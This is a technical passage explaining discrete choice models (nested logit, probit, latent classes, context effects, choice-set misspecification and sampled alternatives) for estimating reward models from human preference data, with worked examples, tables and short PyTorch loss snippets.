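Someone who likes cats will like both "cat" and "feline", so most of the noise in the appeal of the two words should be the same. The nested logit sorts options into groups, called nests, whose members share part of their noise. For an option $i$ in nest $B$,

$$P(i \mid C) = \frac{e^{r_i/\lambda_B}}{\sum_{j \in B} e^{r_j/\lambda_B}} \cdot \frac{e^{\lambda_B I_B}}{\sum_{D} e^{\lambda_D I_D}}, \qquad I_B = \log \sum_{j \in B} e^{r_j/\lambda_B} .$$

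The sum over $D$ covers all the nests, and only options in the choice set count. The first factor is the probability of choosing $i$ from its nest, and the second is the probability of choosing the nest. The dissimilarity parameter $\lambda_B$ lies between 0 and 1, and the noise terms of two options in nest $B$ have correlation $1 - \lambda_B^2$. If every $\lambda$ is 1, the formula reduces to the plain logit.

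Suppose "cat" and "feline" are in one nest, "dog" is in its own, and all three rewards are 0. The first nest then contributes $2^\lambda$ to the denominator, so the probability of choosing "dog" is $1/(1 + 2^\lambda)$.

| $\lambda$ | Dog | Cat | Feline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Near 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When $\lambda$ is near 0, the model also handles the reversal case correctly. Using the gap of 0.41 estimated from pairs, it predicts that 60% of people choose a type 1 answer, whether the set contains one such answer or two.

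Options in a nest need not be equally good. The log-odds between two of them are $(r_i - r_k)/\lambda$, so a reward gap of 1 gives the better one a 73% chance of being chosen over the other at $\lambda = 1$ and an 88% chance at $\lambda = 0.5$. Small differences matter more at lower $\lambda$ because the two options share more of their noise, and the shared noise cancels. This suits comparisons such as two programs that differ only by a fatal bug, to which the weighted likelihood would give less weight.

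Estimating $\lambda$ requires records that show the same kinds of answers in different combinations. If every record contains "dog", "cat" and "feline", a low $\lambda$ looks the same as a high reward for "dog". The paraphrase test for IIA solves this problem. It estimates $m$, the number of options that the two versions count as, and $m = 2^\lambda$, so an $m$ of 1.5 gives $\lambda = 0.58$. For free text, the analyst has to build the nests from something the answers share, such as clusters of embeddings, and use one $\lambda$ for many nests.

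The formula takes little more computing than the plain logit. However, the likelihood can have several maxima, so the analyst should try several starting values. *A Self-Instructing Course in Mode Choice Modeling* devotes a chapter to this problem. An estimate of $\lambda$ above 1 may mean that the nests are wrong. Bhat and colleagues note that models of this family still assume that everyone has the same tastes.

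### Probit

The probit model replaces Gumbel noise with normal noise that can have any pattern of correlation. With $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the noise,

$$P(i \mid C) = \Pr\big(r_i + \varepsilon_i > r_j + \varepsilon_j \text{ for all } j \neq i\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \Sigma) .$$

For three options with equal rewards and equal variances, the answer happens to be simple. If the noise of "cat" and "feline" has correlation $\rho$ and that of "dog" is independent, the share of "dog" is

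$$\frac14 + \frac{1}{2\pi} \arcsin \frac{1 + \rho}{2} .$$

This gives 0.33 at $\rho = 0$ and 0.50 at $\rho = 1$. At $\rho = 0.75$, which corresponds to $\lambda = 0.5$ in the nested logit, it gives 0.42, almost the same as the nested logit's 0.41.

Other cases require simulation, and *Simulation Methods for Probit and Related Models Based on Convenient Error Partitioning* describes ways to do it. The simplest is to draw the noise many times and count how often each option has the highest noisy reward. A tiny change in a reward usually doesn't change which option is highest in any draw, so the count has a gradient of zero and can't be used to train a network. Smoother simulators avoid this problem, but they need repeated draws for every record at every training step.

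A reward model would also need a rule that turns the similarity of two texts into a correlation, since it cannot estimate a separate correlation for every pair of answers from the data. Unlike nests, such a rule can represent degrees of similarity. A mixed logit can do so too, with less trouble. *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* (McFadden and Train, 2000) cites simulations in which mixed logit approximated probit models as accurately and quickly as a leading probit simulator.

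### Mixed logit and latent classes

The mixed logit assumes that each person follows a plain logit but that the rewards differ between people. The choice probability is an average over the population. If there are $K$ types of people, with shares $w_1, \dots, w_K$ and rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$, then

$$P(i \mid C) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \frac{e^{r_k(x, y_i)}}{\sum_{j \in C} e^{r_k(x, y_j)}} .$$

Economists call this version a latent class model, because nobody records which type a person belongs to. If tastes vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum, and the analyst approximates it by averaging over random draws of the taste parameters.

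Two types are enough for the reversal case. Suppose 60% of people assign a reward of $g$ to type 1 answers and 0 to type 2 answers, and the other 40% do the opposite.

| $g$ | Type 1 in a pair | Each type 1 answer in a triple | Type 2 answer in the triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.576 | 0.324 | 0.353 |
| 5 | 0.599 | 0.302 | 0.397 |
| Very large | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.400 |

With a large $g$, the model reproduces both the pairs and the triples. The average reward is higher for type 1 by $0.6g - 0.4g = 0.2g$, which matches the majority's preference. Because nobody in this example picks the type they dislike, $g$ has no finite estimate without a penalty. McFadden and Train describe this problem and consider it rare in practice, since a fitted model almost always misses something about real choices.

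McFadden and Train prove that a mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes, under mild conditions. The theorem does not show how many types to use or guarantee that the data can identify them.

For a neural reward model, the simplest design is one network with $K$ outputs instead of one. The loss changes as follows:

```python
# reward: records x types x columns, masked as before
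# logw: logarithm of each type's share of the population
logp = torch.log_softmax(reward, dim=2)
index = choice[:, None, None].expand(-1, reward.size(1), 1)
picked = logp.gather(2, index).squeeze(2)
loss = -torch.logsumexp(picked + logw, dim=1).mean()
```

If each annotator labels many records, the program should add up `picked` over each person's records before the last line, since a person's type stays the same. The gradient then trains each output mainly on the people who probably belong to the corresponding type. The extra computation is small, but different starting values can lead to different types.

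McFadden and Train also give a cheap test of whether a mixture is needed. The analyst fits a plain logit, takes a feature $x$ such as length, and computes for each option

$$z_i = \tfrac12 \Big(x_i - \sum_{j \in C} P(j \mid C)\, x_j\Big)^2 .$$

The analyst then fits the logit again with $z$ as an extra feature. A coefficient on $z$ clearly different from zero suggests that people differ in how they weigh $x$. Pairs that split evenly add no information to the test because both options have the same $z$.

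### Which reward to optimise

A latent class model has $K$ rewards, one for each type, but a single policy for everybody needs a single reward. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) that, under weak conditions, the choice data determine how a combined reward orders the options only if it is a weighted sum of the types' rewards. The natural weights are the population shares $w_k$, which give the average reward $\bar r = \sum_k w_k r_k$.

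Other rules can fail because each type's reward has its own arbitrary zero. For example, maximising the lowest reward among the types is as meaningless as taking the minimum of several reward models with different constants.

Fairness rules can still work if they use only differences in reward. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) defines a group's regret as how far a policy falls short of the best policy for that group, and minimises the largest regret across groups. On simulated survey answers from four countries, this method's largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for a single ordinary policy.

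The average is not neutral either. Reward is measured relative to the noise in people's choices, so a group that chooses carefully counts for more than one that chooses hastily but cares just as much. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of rule a social and policy question as well as a technical one.

### Why anonymous pairs are not enough

If each annotator is anonymous and labels one pair, no amount of data reveals the average reward. Here are two populations that choose between answers A and B:

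| Population | Reward gap in favour of A | Share choosing A | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.12 for everyone | 53% | 0.12 |
| Two | 2 for 60% of people, −5 for the other 40% | 53% | −0.80 |

The data are identical, so a plain logit would estimate a gap of 0.12 in both cases, but the average reward favours A in the first population and B in the second. Shirali and colleagues prove that this problem arises for any continuous choice model with at least two types. According to *The Sign Estimator*, the standard fit can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

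With more than two answers, a plain fit produces the Borda ranking, which can also differ from the ranking by average reward. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of people strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, and medium ones have an average of 1. But medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons with each of the others, so the plain fit ranks them first.

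Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys, then varied how often each option appeared among the sampled answers. This could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the winner for 136.

### What a third option adds

Chidambaram and colleagues show that letting each person choose once among three answers can solve the problem. Suppose short, medium and long answers have a feature $x$ of −1, 0 and 1. In one population everyone is indifferent. In the other, half the people have a reward of $2x$ and half have $-2x$. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, but the triples differ:

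| Population | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone indifferent | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Half want long, half want short | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.44 |

In the divided population, the medium answer is almost nobody's favourite. A hundred choices would be enough to tell the two populations apart.

Under a general theorem that Chidambaram and colleagues take from Fox and others (2012), choices from sets of three or more answers identify the whole distribution of tastes. The theorem requires a reward that is linear in the features, features that vary freely in a region around zero, and tastes that are independent of the answers people see. Extreme tastes must also be rare enough for the distribution's moments to determine it. The theorem concerns unlimited data, so it cannot be used to work out how many records a team needs. It also assumes that each person follows a plain logit, so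 near-duplicates in a triple could look like differences in taste.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea with three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each simulated person made one choice between phrases that might describe them. The researchers trained a group of policies directly on the choices. The table gives the accuracy of the best policy for each personality.

| Training | First | Its opposite | Third |
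|---|---|---|---|
| One policy for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Types found from pairs | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Types found from triples | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Using triples instead of pairs improved results for the two opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but the policies remained far worse than those trained with known types. Part of the gain may instead come from the extra information in each choice, since a choice among three near-equal options provides a third more information than a choice between two.

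The requirements are stricter for a fixed list of items, such as a leaderboard of language models, where each type has a free reward for each item. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, prove that even full rankings cannot always identify $k$ types if the list has $2k - 1$ items or fewer. Two types therefore need at least four items, and four are enough. This is consistent with the result for triples, where the features vary from record to record and one set of weights must fit them all. Zhao and colleagues point out that a well-known analysis of an Irish election found four voting blocs from rankings of only five candidates, so quite different blocs might fit the same votes equally well.

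With six items, two types are identifiable except in rare special cases, and with eight items the same holds for up to six types. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) shows that two types over four or more items can be identified without full rankings, using either the top three places or single choices from sets of two, three and four items.

### Several answers from the same person

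Recording who gave each answer is another way to learn about tastes. Suppose everyone in the two populations above compares A and B twice, without remembering their first answer. In population one, 28% would choose A both times, compared with 47% in population two, because the people there who like A are consistent. Shirali and colleagues use answers linked by person to estimate how much reward gaps vary between people, then correct the likelihood for that variation. The correction is approximate, but it needs only two labels per person, which can be about different pairs.

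Estimating each person's own reward takes far more data. Chidambaram and colleagues show that it requires at least as many varied pairs per person as the reward has features, which would be 4,096 for the LLaMA features mentioned earlier.

Shirali and colleagues also found a way to get the average reward exactly, if a person of every type labels each pair. Keep only the pairs on which all the types agree. With $\Delta_k$ for type $k$'s reward gap in favour of A, the log-odds that they agree on A rather than B are

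$$\log \frac{\prod_k \sigma(\Delta_k)}{\prod_k \sigma(-\Delta_k)} = \sum_k \Delta_k ,$$

which is the average gap times the number of types, if all are equally common. They tried this on pairs of chatbot answers, with three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium texts. A reward model trained on unanimous labels agreed with the true average reward on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for an ordinary one. The gain required many more labels, because the researchers kept drawing new ones for each pair until all three types agreed.

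When people are available only once, *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes using the time they take to answer. An even split can reflect lasting differences in taste, but it can also come from forcing a choice on people who have no preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when disagreement has each cause. Offering a "no preference" button or repeating a question helps to separate the two.

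### When one option changes the appeal of another

Psychologists and market researchers have found choice patterns that no random utility model can produce. In such a model, adding an option can never make people choose one of the others more often. In the attraction effect, adding an option that is clearly worse than B, but not clearly worse than A, makes people choose B more often. For example, B might be a thorough but long answer and A a short one, and the new option is as long as B but less thorough. In the compromise effect, people choose an option more often when a new one makes it seem like a compromise between extremes. For example, people choosing between a one-paragraph answer and a three-paragraph answer might choose the three-paragraph one more often when a ten-paragraph answer is added.

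Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, propose a model in which every option on the screen can push the appeal of every other up or down. With $u_{iz}$ for the effect of option $z$ on option $i$,

$$P(i \mid C) = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_{z \in C \setminus i} u_{iz}\big)}{\sum_{j \in C} \exp\big(\sum_{z \in C \setminus j} u_{jz}\big)} .$$

Suppose options A and B have no effect on each other, so each is chosen half the time when only those two are offered. A decoy D raises B's utility by 0.7 and has no effect on A's, while B lowers D's utility by 3 and A leaves it unchanged. With all three offered, the exponentiated utilities are 1 for A, 2.01 for B and 0.05 for D, so B's share rises from 50% to 66%.

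The model has $n(n-1) - 1$ free parameters for $n$ items, or 14,279 for 120 items. A smaller version gives each item two short vectors, $t_i$ for how other items affect it and $c_i$ for how it affects them, and sets $u_{iz} = c_z^\top t_i$. With vectors of length two, 120 items need 480 numbers. The log-likelihood of the full model is concave, but that of the smaller version is not guaranteed to be.

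Choices from sets of a single size can never identify this model. Seshadri and colleagues prove that choices from every set of two different sizes are enough, provided at least one of the sizes is neither 2 nor $n$, the total number of items. For example, all pairs and all triples together are enough when there are four or more items.

The context-dependent model was tested on 5,029 choices of how to commute and 3,157 choices of how to travel to shops in the San Francisco Bay Area. A test against the plain logit rejected IIA with a p-value of $10^{-7}$. On held-out choices, the context-dependent model predicted better than both the plain logit and mixed logits. Travellers' options were not assigned at random, though, so part of the effect may reflect differences between people with and without a car.

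In a third dataset, people saw three nature photographs and picked the one least like the other two. The context-dependent model again predicted best, as one would expect, since the right answer depends entirely on the other photographs. Because every set had three photographs, the researchers needed a penalty to get a unique estimate.

For free text, a network would have to compute the effects from the answers themselves. *DeepHalo* (2026) is a neural choice model that lets the analyst limit how many other options can act together. The attraction effect requires only the influence of one option on another, while the compromise effect involves two other options at once. Such a network must process the whole choice set together. Before its output can serve as a reward for training a policy, the analyst has to decide in which context to score an answer, for example by averaging its score over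 plausible rival answers.

There still seems to be no direct evidence that these effects distort comparisons of AI answers. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tests whether language models that imitate particular people reproduce the attraction and compromise effects, but it tests this with product purchases. A team that suspects such effects can add a clearly worse answer for a random half of its annotators and check whether they choose any of the other answers more often than the other half does.

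### Choosing a model

The choice should depend on what a team finds in its own records.

| Finding | Model to fit |
|---|---|
| Pairs and larger sets imply the same reward gaps | Plain logit |
| The gaps differ only in sets with near-duplicates | Nested logit |
| People agree with themselves much more than with one another | Latent classes, then the average reward |
| An inferior option increases another option's share | Context-dependent model |

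If several findings apply, it is best to remove near-duplicates first, because a flexible model can fit the data even if it assumes the wrong cause. For instance, a latent-class model can fit the reversal case even if the reversal comes from noise shared by similar answers. A more complex model is worth keeping only if it predicts held-out choices better, including choices from set sizes that were not in its training data.

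For most reward models, the plain logit on carefully built choice sets is still a sensible default. Xu and colleagues say that the IIA problem is not pronounced when a team fits rewards to ordinary pairs and then optimises a policy. Ignoring differences in taste can also do little harm. In the experiment with three simulated types, the ordinary reward model agreed with the average reward on nearly 90% of pairs, even though the types had opposite preferences. In the four-country survey simulation, where each person answered 32 questions, identifying the types raised average accuracy only from 73.0% to 73.5%.

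To build such sets, a team can cluster the candidate answers and show at most one from each cluster. It should keep the mix of answers the same throughout data collection, because the plain fit still depends on that mix when tastes differ. Storing an anonymous identifier for each annotator and including some sets of three takes little extra work, and lets the team fit a latent class model later without collecting the data again.

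## When the recorded choice set is incomplete or was not chosen at random

Every estimate so far relies on the recorded choice set, because the rejected options make up most of the denominator. The estimates can go wrong if the person considered different options from the ones the analyst assumes, or if a recommender picked the options to suit the person's tastes. The set may also be correct but too large to score.

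### Options that the person never considered

With a question on a screen, the analyst can at least list what the person saw. Many other kinds of behaviour also reveal preferences but come with no list. Jeon and colleagues propose reading such behaviour as a "reward-rational choice" from a set that nobody wrote down. The analyst supplies two things: the set $C$ of things the person could have done, and a grounding function $\psi$, which translates each of them into trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions. With reward in units of choice noise, the probability of behaviour $c$ is

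$$P(c \mid C) = \frac{\exp\big(\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\big(\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\big)} .$$

This is the multinomial logit again, with each option's reward averaged over the trajectories $\xi$ it could stand for.

| What the person does | Assumed choice set | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a task | Every trajectory the person could have shown | Itself |
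| Pushes a moving robot arm | Every possible push | The robot's path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping on the spot, or finishing the planned path |
| Improves the robot's path | The old path and the new one | Itself |

The same approach works for a user who rewrites a chatbot's draft. If the choice set contains only the draft and the rewrite, the record is an ordinary pairwise comparison. If it contains everything the user could have written, the record implies that the rewrite is close to the best possible text. A user in a hurry who fixed one error and left three would then seem to prefer keeping the other three.

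*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when the assumed choice set is wrong. In its example, a shopper notices only an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw the cheaper, larger packet concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

They sorted such errors by how the assumed set differs from the real one, and by whether the best option in either set was really available to the person. They simulated each class in four 20-by-20 grid worlds, with lava to avoid and a goal in one corner. A simulated person gave the best demonstration in a randomly drawn set, and a robot inferred the reward from that demonstration, once with the right set and once with a wrong one. Regret is the true reward lost by using the wrong set, and a negative value means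 the wrong set happened to help.

| Class | The assumed set | Was the best option available to the person? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Omits some real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds options the person lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Omits some and adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds options the person lacked | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Omits some and adds others | No | 2.059 |

Median regret was zero in every class, so most errors did not change what the robot did. The results for A1 and A2 mirror each other because swapping the two sets turns one error into the other. B3 is the dangerous class because the person's choice can be the worst option in the assumed set. Suppose someone can show only two long routes through lava and picks the slightly better one. If the assumed set omits the other route and adds several short, safe ones, the robot concludes that the person likes long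 routes and lava.

The mean for B3 depends on a few extreme runs, including one with a regret of 24.7. Its standard error is about 1.3 with 24 runs per class, so the ranking of the classes depends more on this argument than on the averages.

### Is it safer to assume too much or too little?

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large choice set, since that makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. They consider a person who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. The person wants to keep the cup upright but can't avoid spilling some coffee. If the robot assumes the person could have shown any trajectory, it learns that spilling is desirable.

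Two results have been proved for a person who always picks the best available option. If the robot assumes too large a choice set, it can become certain of a wrong reward. If it assumes too small a set, the worst outcome is that it learns nothing, because a set containing only the person's choice fits every reward equally well.

Waiting for people to demonstrate their full range of options takes too long. Suppose a person can either tilt a cup or turn it over, and tilting has a reward 5 units higher. After 50 demonstrations, there is at most a 29% chance that the person has turned the cup over even once. Jonnavittula and Losey therefore generate the alternatives themselves, by adding noise to each demonstration or by simulating a person who gives fewer commands or changes them less often. Ten students taught a real robot arm three tasks in which the controls prevented a perfect demonstration.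 The method recovered the intended reward more accurately than one that assumed people could demonstrate anything.

Part of that success comes from the choice of alternatives. Clumsier versions of a demonstration usually spill more coffee, so comparing the demonstration with them pushes the estimate towards careful carrying. The method would give a misleading estimate if someone had deliberately chosen a rough but quick movement.

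The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because in both papers the serious harm comes from adding options that the person never had. A set that only omits real options belongs to class A1, where mean regret was close to zero. The papers do disagree about confidence. The proof that sets that are too small make a robot cautious covers only people who choose perfectly, and in the grid worlds such sets tended to make the robot overconfident. When choices are noisy, removing an option that resembles the chosen one can make the robot more certain.

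### Annotators who stop reading early

A record of every option on the screen may include options the person never considered. Jagabathula, Mitrofanov and Vulcano (2023), in *Demand Estimation under Uncertain Consideration Sets*, report that customers of online platforms usually consider only a small part of the listings. Models that represent how customers narrow down the listings before choosing clearly outperformed standard choice models on platform data.

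Annotators who face seven long answers may also read only some of them. Suppose one answer has a reward of 2, the other six have a reward of 0, and everyone reads only the first three. If the order is random, the good answer is among those three in 3/7 of records and is chosen in 34% of all records. A logit model fitted as if everyone had read all seven estimates its lead as 1.12 instead of 2. If the good answer always comes first and the others are shuffled, the estimated lead is 3.10. If it always comes last, nobody chooses it and its estimated reward goes to minus infinity.

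With a random order, each of the seven positions should receive about 14% of the choices. If half of the annotators stop after three answers, each of the first three positions gets 24% and each of the last four gets 7%. A team that finds this pattern can switch to smaller sets, or it can model how far people read. With $q_k$ for the share of people who read exactly the first $k$ answers and $C_k$ for those answers,

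$$P(i \mid C) = \sum_{k} q_k\, P(i \mid C_k),$$

where $P(i \mid C_k)$ is zero if answer $i$ is not in $C_k$. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity*, call this approach "integrating over" the unknown sets and trace it to work by Charles Manski in 1977. Its usual drawback is the number of possible sets. Seven answers have 127 non-empty subsets, but if people read from the top, only seven are possible.

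The formula assumes that how far someone reads is unrelated to the noise in their choice. This assumption fails for people who stop reading as soon as they find an answer they like. A sign of this is that people often choose the last answer they scrolled to.

### Sets tailored to the person

Even when the record is complete and the person read every option, the estimates can be biased if a recommender picked the options. For example, a product that suggests replies may learn that one user writes formally and show that user mostly formal suggestions. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, show that this can cause bias when option sets and tastes both vary between people, but not when only one of them does. Choosing options based on the prompt doesn't cause this bias either, because the reward already takes the prompt into account.

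Their example has people choosing a pet. A quarter of them are cat people, who choose a cat over a dog three times out of four. The rest are dog people, with the opposite preference. Nobody ever chooses a fish. Cat people see cat and dog three quarters of the time, and cat, dog and fish otherwise. For dog people the proportions are reversed. With 1,600 people, the records look like this:

| Set shown | Cat people | Dog people | Choices of "dog" | Share | True share |
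|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | 300 | 300 | 300 | 50% | 62.5% |
| Cat, dog, fish | 100 | 900 | 700 | 70% | 62.5% |

The fish mostly appears to people who already prefer dogs, so adding it seems to make dogs more popular. A comparison of the two set sizes would reject IIA even though every person obeys it. A context-dependent model would fit the pattern well but wrongly predict that showing a fish to everyone would raise the share of people who choose dogs.

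Tomlinson and colleagues prove that people who each follow a plain logit model can together produce any pattern of choice probabilities if the choice sets they face depend on who they are. One therefore can't tell from the choices and choice sets alone whether an apparent context effect is real.

### Weighting by the probability of the set

Inverse-probability weighting corrects the estimates by giving more weight to records in which a person saw a set that such people rarely see. Let $z_k$ be what the team knows about the person in record $k$, and let $M$ be the number of different sets in the data. The loss becomes

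$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\sum_k \frac{1}{M\, \Pr(C_k \mid z_k)} \log P_\theta(c_k \mid C_k) .$$

In the pet example, $M = 2$. A cat person who saw the pair gets a weight of $1/(2 \times 0.75) = 0.67$, and a dog person who saw it gets $1/(2 \times 0.25) = 2$. The 600 records of pairs then count as 200 cat people and 600 dog people, which matches their shares in the population. The weighted share of "dog" is $(50 + 450)/800 = 62.5\%$, and the three-option records give the same figure. The weights add noise, so the 1,600 weighted records give only about as much precision as 1,200 equally weighted ones.

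Weighting needs two conditions:

- $z$ must contain everything about the person that influenced the set. This is realistic if an algorithm chose the options and the team stored its inputs. It is much less realistic if people found the options by browsing.
- Every set in the data must have some chance of being shown to every kind of person. A recommender that always shows its four top-scoring replies fails this condition, and no weighting can repair the data.

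When the options are free text, almost every set is unique, so counting how often each set appears doesn't help. The team can instead compute the set's probability under a reference rule that ignores the user, then divide it by the set's probability under the rule actually used. Both probabilities should be conditioned on the prompt.

The alternative is to put $z$ into the reward function, so that the model predicts different tastes for different people. This requires a $z$ that explains people's tastes, which are usually harder to explain than how an algorithm picked the options. The team also ends up with several rewards to combine, as with a latent class model.

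### How much tailoring matters in real data

Tomlinson and colleagues re-examined the San Francisco travel surveys, which researchers had used as evidence for context effects. The people who prepared the data had inferred each traveller's options from personal details. For example, they counted walking as an option for trips under four miles, and driving as an option for people with a licence and a car in the household. The table shows how much adding context effects to a model improves its log-likelihood.

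| Data | Without personal details | With personal details |
|---|---|---|
| Travel to work | 85 ($p < 10^{-10}$) | 20 ($p = 0.08$) |
| Travel to shops | 96 ($p < 10^{-10}$) | 29 ($p = 0.36$) |
| Hotel bookings on Expedia | 2,345 ($p < 10^{-10}$) | 2,294 ($p < 10^{-10}$) |

In the travel data, most of the apparent context effect disappears once the model includes information about the traveller, which considerably weakens the evidence for context-dependent models. The effect remains in the hotel data, but details such as the number of children in the party are weak predictors of taste in hotels, so the test is less conclusive there.

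For the hotels, the researchers estimated how the search results depended on the details of the search and then weighted the records. After weighting, customers' apparent dislike of high prices was much weaker. This makes sense if Expedia mostly shows hotels that suit the customer, because the cheapest of those is an attractive pick, while a low price among random hotels would more often come with a bad location. The weighted log-likelihood was also higher, at about −787,000 compared with −839,000, but that may only mean choices from random sets are easier to predict. The data contained no choices from random sets with which to test the correction directly.

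A simulation with known tastes shows why ordinary held-out data don't reveal the problem. As the choice sets became more tailored, unweighted models got better at predicting held-out choices from tailored sets and worse at predicting choices from random sets. Weighting improved the plain logit's predictions for random sets.

The most reliable remedy is to show randomly selected options in a small share of sessions. The team can fit the model to those records alone, or use them to check a model fitted with weights to all the records.

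### Sets too large to score

Sometimes a person chooses from a huge set. A support agent, for example, might know a library of 10,000 standard replies well and pick one for each customer. Computing the logit's denominator then takes 10,000 passes through the network for every record. McFadden's *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* (1978) solved this problem for people choosing among all the homes in a city. The analyst can keep the chosen option, draw a few of the others, and fit the logit to this smaller set.

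The derivation that Dekker and Bansal (2021), in *A Bayesian perspective on sampling of alternatives*, set out uses only Bayes' rule. Let $C$ be the full set, $D$ the sampled one, and $\pi(D \mid i)$ the probability of drawing $D$ when the person chose $i$. Given that the analyst drew $D$, the probability that $i$ was the choice is

$$P(i \mid D) = \frac{\pi(D \mid i)\, P(i \mid C)}{\sum_{j \in D} \pi(D \mid j)\, P(j \mid C)} .$$

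The sum needs only the options in $D$, because $D$ always contains the chosen one. Under the logit, $P(i \mid C)$ and every $P(j \mid C)$ have the same denominator, the sum over all 10,000 replies, so it cancels:

$$P(i \mid D) = \frac{e^{r_i + \log \pi(D \mid i)}}{\sum_{j \in D} e^{r_j + \log \pi(D \mid j)}} .$$

This is a logit on the small set with a known correction added to each reward. If the analyst draws the other options with equal probability, the correction is the same for every option in $D$ and cancels too. For example, if there are 10 options and the analyst draws two to go with the chosen one, $\pi(D \mid i)$ is $1/36$ whichever of the three options in $D$ the person chose. McFadden calls this property uniform conditioning.

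Uneven sampling does need the correction. Suppose the library has 9,000 routine replies and 1,000 specialised ones, and the analyst pairs each chosen reply with a random one from the other group. If all the replies were equally appealing, agents would choose a routine one 90% of the time, and the uncorrected fit would give routine replies a lead of $\log 9 = 2.20$ in estimated reward. The probability of drawing a given pair is $1/1{,}000$ if the agent chose the routine reply and $1/9{,}000$ if they chose the specialised one. The corrections are the logs of these probabilities and differ by $\log 9$, which cancels the routine replies' lead.

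If the analyst includes each rival $j$ independently with probability $q_j$, then $\pi(D \mid i)$ is proportional to $1/q_i$, and the correction takes one line in the PyTorch program, before the line that masks the empty cells:

```python
# q: probability that the sampler includes each option (1 in empty cells)
reward = reward - torch.log(q)
```

The chosen option gets its own correction as well, although it is always in the set.

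McFadden's result also requires that $D$ could have been recorded whichever of its options was chosen. Pairing the winner with the highest-scoring rejected answer violates this condition. In the basil example, the pair of A and C appeared only when a person had chosen C, so $\pi(\{A, C\} \mid A) = 0$, and ignoring this caused the runaway reward of C.

The number of rivals to draw depends on how good they are. If rewards are nearly equal, one choice among ten sampled options carries 90% of the information that a choice from a very large set would. In a real library, however, most random replies are irrelevant to the customer, so a choice over them provides little information about the rewards. Dekker and Bansal cite advice to sample at least an eighth of the full set and preferably a quarter. Drawing plausible replies more often, and applying the correction, makes a smaller sample more informative.

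### Where sampling breaks down

The cancellation depends on IIA. Suppose people choose the guess "dog" 50% of the time and "cat" and "feline" 25% each, and we pair each choice with one of the other two guesses at random. In the sampled pairs of "dog" and "cat", "dog" is chosen twice as often as "cat", just as in the full set. But people who saw only those two words would choose each half the time. Sampled pairs therefore can't replace pairs that people actually saw.

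Switching to a nested logit does not solve this by itself, because the model requires the sum over the whole nest and the sampled pair is missing "feline". Guevara and Ben-Akiva extended McFadden's method to models with correlated options by adding a correction that estimates the missing part of each sum. For latent classes, Dekker and Bansal point to a method that alternates between guessing each person's class and estimating a weighted logit for each class. It performed well with samples as small as 5% of the full set.

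Sampling also can't correct the error caused by including options the person never considered. Guevara (2026), in *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set*, simulated 1,000 people who each considered 10 out of 100 options. A model fitted as if each person had considered all 100 overestimated the ratio of two reward weights by 32%.

Leaving out doubtful options is safer than including them, but only if the rule for leaving them out treats the remaining options alike. Crawford and colleagues proposed building a smaller set from a person's own choices over time. *Correction for Craword, Griffith and Iaria (2021)* (Crawford, Griffith and Iaria, 2022) adds a symmetry condition because the original condition did not guarantee correct estimates.

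Guevara tested a version that uses each person's previous choices. With five earlier choices from an unchanging set, the estimated ratio was only 4.6% too high, within the range of chance, but one weight with a true value of 0.5 was estimated at 0.185. A single earlier choice shows why most clearly. If someone picks A one day and B the next, the opposite order was equally likely, so the estimated gap between their rewards is zero whatever the true rewards are. Recovering ratios but shrinking the scale makes the method poorly suited to reward models, because their scale affects how strongly a policy responds. When the options changed between choices, even the ratio was 13% too low.

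### What to log

Most of these corrections are easy if the team stored the right information when the person made the choice, and many are impossible otherwise.

| What to store | What it allows |
|---|---|
| The full text of every option on the screen | Computing the right denominator |
| The order of the options, and how far the person scrolled | Finding options that nobody read |
| The source of each option, such as the model, its version and its settings | Testing whether some sources appear mainly for some people |
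| The rule that selected the set, its version and its inputs | Working out whether the set depended on the person |
| The probability the rule gave to this set or to each option | Weighting and sampling corrections |
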